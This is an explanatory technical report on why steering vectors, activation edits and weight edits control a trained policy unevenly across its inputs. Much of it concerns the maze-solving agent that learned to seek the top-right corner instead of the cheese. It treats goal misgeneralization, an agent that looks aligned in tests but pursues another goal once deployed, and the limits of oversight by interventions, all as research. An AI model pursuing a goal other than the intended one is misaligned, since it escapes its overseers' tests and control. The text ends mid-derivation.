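# Why controllability of a learned policy varies across regions of its input space

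## Policies, training coverage and ways to change a trained network

In machine learning, a policy is a function from what an agent observes to probabilities over the actions it might take. Most policies of current interest are trained neural networks, and engineers have several ways of changing their behaviour without retraining them from scratch. These interventions work better on some inputs than on others. An edit that redirects an agent in one part of its environment may barely affect it in another, and a change to a language model that works on one prompt may fail on the next. A natural explanation is training coverage, meaning how much training experience fell in a given region of the input space and how varied it was. The input space is the set of all observations or prompts a network could receive, whether or not training contained them. This explanation is plausible but vague, because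 "near the training data" can mean at least three different things.

### How a network learns a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of theoretical results, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, selects an action $a$, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. Training aims to find a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, that collects as much reward as possible over a set number of steps $H$. In many tasks the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal.

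When a run goes better than usual, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers it learns, also called parameters) to make the agent's actions more probable in the states where it took them. The network uses the same weights for every input, so each adjustment also changes its behaviour on inputs the agent has never encountered. This is how a network generalizes, but it may not generalize the way its designer intended.

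A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its actions are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it mostly to predict existing text and usually add some reinforcement learning at the end.

The network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network recomputes its activations on every forward pass (a run from input to output).

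The training distribution describes how often training presented each input. In reinforcement learning the agent partly makes its own training distribution, since its actions determine what it observes next. Theorists describe the result with a visitation distribution, the share of time a policy spends in each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The policy changes during training, so the record of a whole training run combines the states visited by many successive policies. Early habits reinforce themselves. For example, an agent that starts to favour the left-hand corridor early in training gathers little further experience of the right-hand one.

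### Four ways to intervene

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods of adapting a language model by what each one changes. Further training changes the model's weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its activations as it runs. Four kinds of intervention are relevant to this report.

| Intervention | What the operator changes | When | What persists afterwards |
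|---|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | Chosen activations, set to new values | During a forward pass | Nothing |
| Steering vector | A layer's activations, by adding a fixed vector | During a forward pass, often at every generated token | Nothing |
| Weight edit | The network's parameters | Once, before use | The edit, on every later input |
| Control input | An input that training taught the policy to read | Before a forward pass | Nothing |

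In an activation edit, the operator picks a layer, overwrites one or more of its activations, and lets the rest of the forward pass run as usual. If those activations encode where a goal is, the agent may head for the location given by the new values. This kind of edit is called retargeting. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* to redirect the agent whose behavior first prompted the question of regional differences in controllability.

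Steering adds to the activations where an activation edit replaces them. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, the operator substitutes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. The usual recipe for $v$ is the difference of means, which *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes as the most widely used method. The operator collects $n$ inputs $x_i^+$ that show the wanted behaviour and $m$ inputs $x_j^-$ that lack it, records the activations on each, and subtracts one average from the other:

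$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^-)$$

With one example on each side, computing the vector takes a single subtraction. The maze team's earlier blog post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), gives a toy case with two activations. They are (1, 3) when an object is in view and (0, 2) when it is absent, so the vector for the object is (1, 1). Subtracting that vector on later forward passes should push the network towards behaving as if the object were absent.

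Early work on language models also computed steering vectors from single pairs of prompts. A later method, contrastive activation addition, averages over many pairs (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) follows a version in which both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the appended answer, so subtracting their activations cancels much of the question's contribution. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead uses 50 synthetic texts that express a concept and 50 that do not. The method also does not specify where in the network to read the activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) computes a candidate vector for each layer and token position and selects one.

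A steering vector therefore introduces a second dataset, the examples used to compute it. An input can be well covered by the network's training data and still be unlike those examples, so "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous unless the dataset is specified.

A weight edit replaces the parameters $W$ with $W + \Delta W$. The change $\Delta W$ may be a small correction to a single fact, such as which city a model names as a country's capital. It may also be the difference between the weights of two whole networks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions work by Ilharco and colleagues in which such differences can be added or subtracted to edit behaviour, much like steering vectors, but built from weights instead of activations. Since every later forward pass uses the edited weights, an edit meant for one input can also change the outputs for others.

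A control input changes a policy's behavior without modifying the network. The designer trains a policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, where $g$ names a target such as a set of coordinates, and later changes $g$. Instructions to a chat model work in roughly this way, because its developers trained it to follow them. Responding to $g$ is part of the training task, so one can examine directly which combinations of state and target the training contained. The other three interventions rely on structure that training happened to produce, and training never rewarded the network for responding sensibly to them.

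### Controllability depends on the input, the intervention and the target

Controllability, as used here, is how far a given intervention moves behaviour towards a chosen target on a given input. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of target behaviour $y$ on input $x$ before any intervention (its base probability), and $p_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability under intervention $u$, then one simple measure is

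$$c(x, u, y) = p_u(y \mid x) - p_0(y \mid x)$$

All three arguments matter. "This model is steerable" leaves out every one of them.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use stricter terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with guiding dynamical systems. An output is reachable from a starting input if some permitted sequence of control inputs produces it. A system is controllable on a set of outputs only if it can reach all of them from every starting input. Cheng and colleagues argue that existing methods for controlling generative models tend to assume both properties hold.

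Full controllability is a demanding standard, so a weaker version allows failure on a fraction α of starting inputs. In one example, a model begins from one of four openings (a blank start, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey") and must then write a sentence of a requested length. Suppose it can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four openings. With α at 25 per cent, all four lengths count as controllable. The failing opening may be the same for every length or vary between lengths. The label does not distinguish these cases, so it does not show where control fails.

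An average can hide such a failure. If someone turns a thermostat up by two degrees, four rooms near the boiler might warm by 2.4 degrees each and the attic by only 0.4. The average rise across the five rooms is exactly 2 degrees, which matches the request even though the attic is still cold. Thermometers in only the four rooms near the boiler would have shown a higher average, 2.4 degrees, and missed the problem in the attic.

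The average effect measured in tests of a network is a weighted sum of the effects in each region of the input space, where each region's weight is the share of test cases that happened to fall in it. If a region supplies one test case in a hundred, a complete failure there may lower the average by only about one per cent.

### Three meanings of "near the training data"

A hypothetical delivery robot starts every training run in the lobby of an office building and earns a reward when it reaches a parcel. The parcel is always somewhere on the top floor, next to a red door. After training, an engineer edits the robot's internal record of the parcel's location to send the robot elsewhere. Which destinations should be easy to send it to?

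One hypothesis is that controllability falls with distance from the places where training gave reward. Reward strengthens behaviour, so the network's goal-seeking machinery should respond best in situations that resemble past successes. Turner and colleagues reasoned this way about their maze agent, and expected its attraction to the goal to be weaker in situations less like those in which it had collected reward. If so, the robot should be easy to send to another room on the top floor and hard to send to a room off the lobby.

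Another possible explanation is that a policy is easier to control in states it visited more often during training. The robot never found a parcel in the lobby, but it crossed the lobby on every run, so its network had ample practice at producing sensible movements there. If so, the robot should be easy to steer into rooms off the lobby. The maze agent also regularly visited places where it got no reward, since it started at the bottom left and found its goal only in the top-right corner.

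Theorists of reinforcement learning have a measure of coverage in this sense, the concentrability coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often a policy of interest would meet them and how often the data contain them:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. If the policy would spend 10 per cent of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, $C$ is at least 100. If the data omit the situation altogether, $C$ is infinite, and Steier notes that no method can then reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, points out that uniform data over all states and actions would satisfy the condition, but the amount of data needed grows with the number of states. Thinly covered regions are therefore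 normal. These results concern learning a good policy from data, not editing an existing one, so they apply to the hypothesis only by analogy.

The remaining answer concerns whether the training situations varied enough to teach the intended rule. Suppose the robot's tendency to enter a corridor is $w_p f_p + w_d f_d$, where $f_p$ is 1 if the corridor leads to the parcel and 0 otherwise, and $f_d$ does the same for the red door. In training the parcel was always beside the door, so $f_p$ and $f_d$ were always equal, and the reward determined only the sum $w_p + w_d$. A robot with weights (1, 0) follows parcels, one with weights (0, 1) follows red doors, and one with (0.2, 0.8) mostly follows doors, but all three earn the same reward in training. If the engineer then edits the parcel's recorded location, only $f_p$ changes. The edit has its full effect on the first robot, no effect on the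 second, and a fifth of the full effect on the third.

Adding a distinguishing level to training would help more than further runs through the same layout, which would not help at all. A distinguishing level is an environment in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour. For the robot, this would be a building with the parcel on one floor and the red door on another. *A Tutorial* describes a related formal condition, feature coverage, which requires the features in the data to span every dimension of the feature space. The robot's data span only one of two dimensions. On this version of the hypothesis, controllability is high where training separated the intended goal from its substitutes, and the number of visits matters much less. The most relevant experiments are those on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that only coincided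 with the intended one in training.

An alternative explanation for all three versions is that the robot goes to the top floor anyway, so an edit that targets a room there will appear to succeed even if it does nothing. Base probability and coverage are hard to separate, because a policy visits the places it tends to go and training strengthens the tendencies that were rewarded. Comparing the edited network with the unedited one removes part of the problem. Changing the training data while holding the intervention fixed gives better evidence.

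The three meanings have to be adapted for language models. Reward is used mainly in the last stage of training, and the closest equivalent of a visit is a passage of training text. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper on how the first stage of training prepares a model for later ones, assumes that the data cover a task when they include successful responses with at least some minimum probability. Because this definition concerns answers as well as prompts, training data may contain thousands of questions of one type and still not cover the task if the wanted kind of answer is too rare.

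### Why regional differences matter for oversight

People who oversee AI systems test them on the inputs they have. Mini and colleagues open their paper by warning that a model may appear aligned with human goals in these tests and then competently pursue a different goal once deployed. Interventions on a network's internals are attractive partly because they could fix this without anyone having to foresee every situation. But people have to test the interventions too, and will usually do so on familiar inputs.

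If any version of the coverage hypothesis is right, steering vectors and edits will have the least effect in the unfamiliar situations where a policy is most likely to misbehave. Auditors face a related problem when they use steering to test whether a model is sensitive to a concept, as *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* proposes. If the model's output does not change, the model may be insensitive to the concept, or the vector may be weak on those prompts.

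Researchers differ on how far to trust steering even on ordinary inputs. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish reliability, meaning stable behaviour within a domain, from generalization to settings absent when the method was fitted. They judge from the literature that steering vectors built from differences are commonly reliable, but that the evidence on generalization is mixed. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, are more cautious, stressing that effectiveness varies with the concept, the prompt template and the dataset. The formal guarantees that Cheng and colleagues derive do not resolve this disagreement, because they hold only for the distribution of starting inputs that the tester chose.

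Steier recommends estimating coverage before deploying a policy learned from fixed data, and not deploying it where coverage is poor. If coverage also predicted where interventions fail, overseers could apply the same rule to interventions and identify doubtful regions in advance from the training record alone. Without such a predictor, they would have to test each intervention region by region, including regions with few examples to test on.

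## Redirecting a maze-solving agent by editing its activations

Mini and colleagues studied a network that plays a simple video game, in which it moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found activations that encode the location of the cheese and overwrote them to send the mouse to squares that contained no cheese. Some squares were much harder to send it to than others.

### The agent and its training

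A team led by Lauro Langosco had already trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralization. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so its output keeps the image's spatial layout.

The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of games that generate a new level from each random seed. They range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the 25×25 grid when the maze is smaller. No maze contains a loop, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. At each step the network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and assigns probabilities to five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

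During training, the cheese lay at a random spot within the top-right 5×5 squares. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching it, which ended the run. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes. In all of them, heading for the top-right corner brought the mouse to the cheese or close to it, so the reward did little to distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

The two goals can conflict when the cheese lies elsewhere. Most such mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of the mazes with a decision square. In the rest it usually went towards the corner, though in some it reached neither. Its choice was partly predictable from a few distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the corner.

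### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations whose positions correspond roughly to locations in the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations in all. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team found eleven such channels by eye. Mini and colleagues reported in their original post that setting all of channel 55 to zero made the agent seek the cheese slightly but reliably less.

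A channel can track the cheese without influencing what the agent does. To test for influence, the team ran the network on one maze while replacing the eleven channels' activations with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the agent should behave as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze.

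Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the action changed in 11 per cent of cases. The channels therefore influence behaviour largely through the cheese's location, but they must also carry some other information, since the action sometimes changed even when the location did not.

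A second version of the test gave weaker results. It covered every open square in 30 mazes and measured the average change in action probabilities, with eleven randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

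As predicted, the location of the cheese matters when the cheese-tracking channels are replaced but not when the random ones are. However, replacing the cheese-tracking channels has a larger effect than replacing the random ones even when the cheese is in the same place, which the hypothesis does not predict. Mini and colleagues suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour in general. They also point out that an average over all squares can hide a few large changes at important ones. Most squares are in corridors, where the agent has little to decide.

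### Retargeting the agent

The simplest edit changes one activation out of the 32,768. It works as follows.

1. The operator picks a target square and finds the matching cell in the 16×16 grid of channel 55. The match is approximate, because the maze grid is 25×25.
2. The network processes the picture of the maze as usual, up to the layer that contains channel 55.
3. The operator sets the chosen cell to +5.5. Real cheese produces values of around 0.6.
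4. The rest of the forward pass runs normally and yields probabilities for the five actions.
5. The mouse moves, and the operator repeats the edit on the next forward pass.

The team chose the value +5.5 by hand, using a single maze. With this edit, the mouse often walks to the target and ignores the real cheese. In other cases it ignores the target, much as the unedited agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

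Among the other cheese-tracking channels, editing channel 88 has an effect similar to editing channel 55, but Mini and colleagues found that channel 42 influences the agent only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The parts of the maze an operator can control may therefore depend on which channel they edit.

One reader of the original post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only record where the agent believes the cheese to be. Someone replied that changing the believed location is one way to redirect the motivation, so the two descriptions are compatible. The distinction still affects what to expect of the edit. If the edit works by making the agent believe there is cheese where there is none, it should be weak wherever the agent responds weakly to real cheese, and this agent is less likely to pursue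 real cheese the farther it is from the top-right corner.

### A score for each square

To compare targets, Mini and colleagues needed a number for every square. They took the shortest path from the start to the target, found the probability that the agent takes the correct action at each step, and computed the geometric mean. They call the result the normalized path probability. For a path of $n$ steps through squares $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, with correct actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1}$, it is

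$$P_{\text{path}}(s_n \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

The product inside the brackets is the chance that the agent reaches the target without a wrong move or a pause. That chance shrinks as paths get longer, even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. Taking the $n$-th root removes the effect of length, so a path on which every step has probability 0.9 scores 0.9 whether it has five steps or fifty.

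The score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so it can be much higher than the rate at which the agent completes the path. For example, if a path has nine steps with probability 0.95 and one, at a junction, with probability 0.02, its score is $(0.95^9 \times 0.02)^{1/10}$, or about 0.65. The agent walks this path only 1.3 per cent of the time, because it nearly always does something else at the junction.

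The score can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that takes the correct step with probability 0.65 at every square, and otherwise stays put, also scores 0.65. It too walks the path without a pause only 1.3 per cent of the time, but it always arrives eventually.

On 13×13 mazes, the single edit to channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. On a ten-step path, that increase would double the chance of a direct walk, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Editing many channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was larger, which suggests that the network represents the goal redundantly.

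Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. The team concluded that the network must have other ways of locating cheese besides the eleven channels. So when an operator edits those channels, part of the network still processes accurate information about the maze while the edited part carries false information.

### Where retargeting fails

The original post gave only an impression that the edit worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. For the later paper, the team measured this. They used the seven "effective" channels of the eleven, with an edit of +2.3 in each. They removed the cheese from 100 mazes to reduce variance and targeted each open square in turn. They then grouped the squares by their distance, in steps through the maze, from the route between the start and the top-right corner, and averaged the scores in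 each group.

The average falls with distance, from about 0.9 for squares on the route to less than 0.3 at 25 steps away and about 0.2 at the greatest distances, around 50 steps. An agent that chose among its five actions at random would also score 0.2, so for the most remote squares the edited agent is about as likely to walk directly to the target as one moving at random.

A square's distance from this route can differ from its distance from the zone where the agent was rewarded in training. In a 25×25 maze, a square beside the start can be one step off the route but roughly 40 steps or more from the top-right 5×5 squares. The graph groups it with a square one step off the route near the corner. Conversely, a square inside the reward zone may be far from the route, at the end of a long branch that leaves the route much earlier. In a maze without loops, two squares on either side of a wall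 can be dozens of steps apart.

The result therefore does not show that control weakens with distance from past rewards. Control may instead be stronger where the agent travelled in training, which would fit the result at least as well because a trained agent heading for the cheese would have followed much of the same route. But the paper does not report how often the agent visited each kind of square in training, and the graph does not separate the start of the route from its end.

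It also fits the simplest explanation, that the agent tends to go that way regardless of the edit. Even without the edit, scores are higher for squares near the route. To allow for this, Mini and colleagues divided the score under the edit by the unedited agent's score. The ratio stays above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit made the agent more likely to head for the target, even in the most remote parts of the maze. Squares with a low base probability have more room for proportional growth, so the ratio and the raw score can still rank squares differently.

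A ratio above 1 can be of little practical use. Raising the score of a 30-step path from 0.25 to 0.30 makes the direct walk about 240 times more probable, but its probability remains below one in a trillion.

Maze size is one of two features of the measurement that probably make the decline steeper. The team found that average scores fall as mazes get larger, though they had earlier thought, from looking at a few examples, that larger mazes were easier to control. Only large mazes contain squares 40 or 50 steps from the route, so the graph mixes the effect of distance with the effect of size.

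The score can also fall with distance from the route because of how it combines steps. Suppose the edited agent takes the correct action with probability 0.95 at every step along the route and 0.5 at every step off it. A target ten steps along the route and two steps off it scores 0.85, while one ten steps along and twenty off scores 0.62. The agent is equally controllable at every off-route square in this example, and the score falls only because off-route steps make up more of the path. Testing whether control itself weakens with distance would require comparing single decisions, such as the probability of the correct turn at junctions near the route and far from it.

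The large artificial values are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the team replaced the eleven channels' values with ones the network had produced in mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent in most cases still headed for the top right instead of the remote target.

### Two steering vectors with opposite asymmetries

The team also used a steering vector, which they called the cheese vector. With the mouse at the start of the maze, they recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese and took the difference. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations on every forward pass as the mouse moved through the maze. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

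When the mouse is at the start, the effect is trivial, because subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Everywhere else, the picture differs from the two used to make the vector, so the subtraction isn't guaranteed to work. A random vector of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so not every disturbance simply makes it ignore the cheese.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at one particular location, so subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would supply information the network already has. As this predicts, Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector from one maze worked in another, even one with completely different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector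 had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese, though in at least one it did not.

The cheese vector gives only regional control, fairly clearly because of how the operator built it rather than how the network was trained. The operator used a single cheese position, so the vector works near that position and fails elsewhere. A new vector made from the maze in question restores the effect.

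In a follow-up post, Turner, who supervised the project, described a second vector, called the top-right vector. The agent often stops short of the extreme top-right corner, but is more strongly drawn there when an open path leads to it. Turner therefore computed the vector as the difference between the activations in an ordinary maze and those in a copy with such a path. Adding the vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner.

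| Operation | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Less pull towards the cheese | Strong effect; the agent usually heads for the top right |
| Add the cheese vector | More pull towards the cheese | Almost no effect |
| Add the top-right vector | More pull towards the corner | Strong effect |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Less pull towards the corner | Almost no effect |

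The two operations that worked sent the agent towards the top right, where it tends to go when no cheese attracts it, and the two that failed would not have done so even if they had worked. This suggests that a network is easier to steer towards its default behaviour than away from it, but four results from one agent are weak evidence. Grietzer's explanation also accounts for the failure of adding the cheese vector without assuming that default behaviour matters. Turner could not explain why subtracting the top-right vector failed.

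The top-right vector's effect also depended on its strength. In one maze, it had a minor effect at half strength and a large effect at full strength. Raising it to five times full strength added little, and at twenty times full strength, the agent mostly moved down or left. The vector changed behaviour mainly in the upper-right quarter of that maze.

The top-right vector transferred between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, but not perfectly. A vector made in a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger maze. This is probably because small mazes sit in the middle of the 25×25 grid, surrounded by wall, so their top-right corner is near the centre of the picture. If so, this vector also encodes a position in the picture rather than a general concept of "the corner".

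### Later work on similar agents

Several later studies have tried to control or explain agents of this kind, but none has repeated the map of success by region. Langosco's team had trained fifteen networks that are well suited to this. They differ in the size of the zone where the cheese could appear, from a single square in the corner to 15×15 squares. If the size of that zone determines which squares are easy to target, the map should change from network to network.

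Turner tried the cheese vector on the other networks and found that subtracting it worked on every one that ever detoured for cheese. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never did, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove. The result was less clean for the 14×14 network, and ambiguous for the 2×2 network, which rarely sought cheese. These visual checks on individual mazes show that the vector works on more than one network, but not whether wider cheese placement makes remote squares easier to target.

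*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a blog post about the 5×5 network, comes closest to a regional measurement. It examines the last convolutional layer, where several channels correspond to directions of movement. For example, a high total activation in channel 121 means "go up". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is inside the top-right 5×5 squares, but often leads to the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Channel 121 points to the cheese less often the farther the cheese is from that corner.

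This may help explain why retargeting fails. The channels that Mini and colleagues edited are halfway through the network and track the cheese wherever it is. Later channels have to turn that location into a direction, and they do so less reliably when the cheese is far from the corner near which the agent was rewarded in training. An edit could therefore put the correct location into the middle of the network and still have little effect on the final action. Squares far from the corner are often also far from the agent's usual route, so an experiment would have to vary the two distances separately to tell which one matters.

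The same post describes a test of whether channel 121 contributes to the failures. With the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 15×15 mazes, the original agent found it in 40 per cent of 1,000 mazes. Modifying channel 121 raised this to 52 per cent. The intervention improved control in a region that training had not rewarded, but the test covered only that corner.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined how Langosco's agents behave in mazes without cheese. In one such maze, the agent moved up with a probability above 80 per cent. To check whether it simply tended to move up, they built a maze in which the useful move was left, and the agent chose left with 96 per cent probability. Each result comes from a single maze, but together they show how strongly the agent favours its default route even without cheese. The regional map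 also used mazes without cheese, so every edit in it had to overcome this default.

#### When contrasting examples fail

Computing a steering vector requires examples whose activations differ when the agent chooses. In the maze, the cheese is visible from the start, so the pictures with and without it already differ before the mouse moves. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, studied a simpler case in which that condition fails. Their agent was trained only to reach its goal, which it can do by an upper or a lower route. Without edits, it took the upper route with probability 0.43.

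They first built a difference-of-means vector from upper-route and lower-route runs. With this vector the probability of the upper route was 0.41, no better than before. The reason is that the agent sees the same thing at the fork whichever way it is about to go. Its activations $h$ are therefore identical in both sets of examples, and the contrast at that point is

$$h^{+} - h^{-} = h - h = 0$$

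Averaging over whole runs gives a non-zero vector, but that vector reflects what the agent sees after it has chosen a route and does not control the choice.

Poupart and colleagues instead calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of each action the agent took, and gave more weight to actions that led to the preferred route. In simplified form, their vector is

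$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the score that followed action $a_t$, $b$ is a baseline for comparison, $o_t$ is the observation, and $\nabla_h$ gives the direction in which a change to the activations raises the action's probability fastest. This vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82. Another fitted for the lower route raised its probability from 0.57 to 0.83.

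Both methods used the same trained agent, so its training coverage was identical. An operator who had tried only the standard vector might have concluded that the agent could not be controlled at the fork. Poupart and colleagues measured only the agent's preference between the two routes, so their results do not show whether control varied across the grid.

#### Agents with several goals

In more complex games, an agent may have no activation that holds its current goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports on an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The study used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the agent's activations, to predict what the agent would do next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's observations. Using the probe directions as steering vectors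 did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent further, each on a single task such as hunting cows or making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the retrained copy. Most of these tasks were already useful in the original game, so the experiment did not show that the method could give the agent arbitrary new goals.

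The clearest differences between targets come from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on Heist, then tested it in a cross-shaped maze that had no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could go straight to any object, but it collected the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs.

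This network uses the same channels for all objects, and their overall activation level changes as the agent collects keys. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could therefore redirect the agent. In the last convolutional layer, a constant of +4.8 sent it to the green key first in 94 per cent of runs. The best result in that layer was 52 per cent for the red key and only 3 per cent for the gem.

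The researchers suggest that the red key is hard to target because it always came last among the keys in training. The results also depend heavily on which layer the operator edits, and a target that seems nearly out of reach from one layer can be moderately easy to select from another. Editing the second convolutional layer gave a best result of 75 per cent for the red key, and editing the first sent the agent to the gem in up to 50 per cent of runs.

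Another edit targeted locations. Setting activations to zero over three arms of the cross sent the agent into the fourth arm in every test, and editing a set of 13 channels was enough to keep it out of any chosen arm, whichever object was there. Control was equally good in all four arms, but the arms have similar shapes and differ little in how familiar or remote they are. In the experiments with the added constant, the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms, so those success rates compare objects rather than locations.

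## Why the same intervention has unequal effects on different inputs

An edit to a network's activations passes through the later layers before it affects behaviour, and those layers process it differently depending on the input. The effect also depends on how likely the target behaviour was before the edit. Either factor can make an intervention appear to fail in some regions of the input space, but only the first means that the network responds less there.

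### The sensitivity of the later layers

Let $h$ be the activations at the edited layer when the network processes input $x$. The later layers turn $h$ into a list of scores called logits, written $z(h)$, with one for each possible action or token. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. If an operator adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$, and the push is small, the logits change by roughly

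$$z(h + \alpha v) - z(h) \approx \alpha J(x)\,v$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one activation, measured at the activation values that $x$ produces. The operator uses the same $\alpha$ and $v$ on every input, so any difference in the result comes from $J(x)$.

$J(x)$ varies partly because different inputs switch on different units. In many networks, a unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. When the sum is well below zero, small changes to the unit's inputs don't change its output. The units that carry an edit's effect from the edited layer to the logits therefore differ between inputs.

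Many language models rescale each list of activations to a standard size before the next layer uses it, so adding a vector of fixed length has less influence on inputs whose activations are large. Raising $\alpha$ eventually has little further effect on any input, because the rescaled list already points almost entirely along $v$.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Four activations feed three on-off units, whose outputs sum to a score. A positive score puts the input in class A. Two class-B inputs score zero, and the operator adds the difference-of-means vector that should move them into class A. The table gives the published scores at full strength and the half-strength scores calculated from the same weights.

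| Input | No edit | Half strength | Full strength | Unit responsible at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class-B input | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | The third, which is off for all unedited inputs |
| Second class-B input | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | The first, which is also on for some class-A inputs |

At half strength only the second input responds, but at full strength the first responds twice as much as the second. Which input is more controllable therefore depends on the intervention's strength. The formula also fails on the first input. All three units are off there, so $J(x)$ is zero and the formula predicts no effect at any strength, but the third unit switches on once $\alpha$ passes two-thirds.

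In a network made only of such units and weighted sums, the formula is exact until the first unit switches. In a smooth network, the error grows roughly with $\alpha^2$. The single-activation edit in the maze network used a value about nine times what real cheese produces, so slopes measured on the unedited network may predict its effect poorly.

Averaging the slopes over inputs hides these differences. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool for interpreting activations that uses a Jacobian of the later layers averaged over prompts. This average can show what a direction usually does, but not which inputs make it do something else.

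The relevant input can also change during a task. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on language models that must decide whether to call a tool, ask for clarification or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one fixed-direction method scored slightly higher than prompting on the first decision (42.0 against 40.5 per cent) but lower on follow-up (16.25 against 24.5 per cent). By then the conversation is longer and $J(x)$ is different, but the benchmark does not test whether this caused the drop.

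### What training fits directly

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a standard result called the policy gradient theorem shows how much each state contributes to the training signal. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $U(\theta)$ the total reward that the policy collects on average. Ignoring the number of steps left in a run, the direction that raises $U$ fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta U \;\propto\; \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

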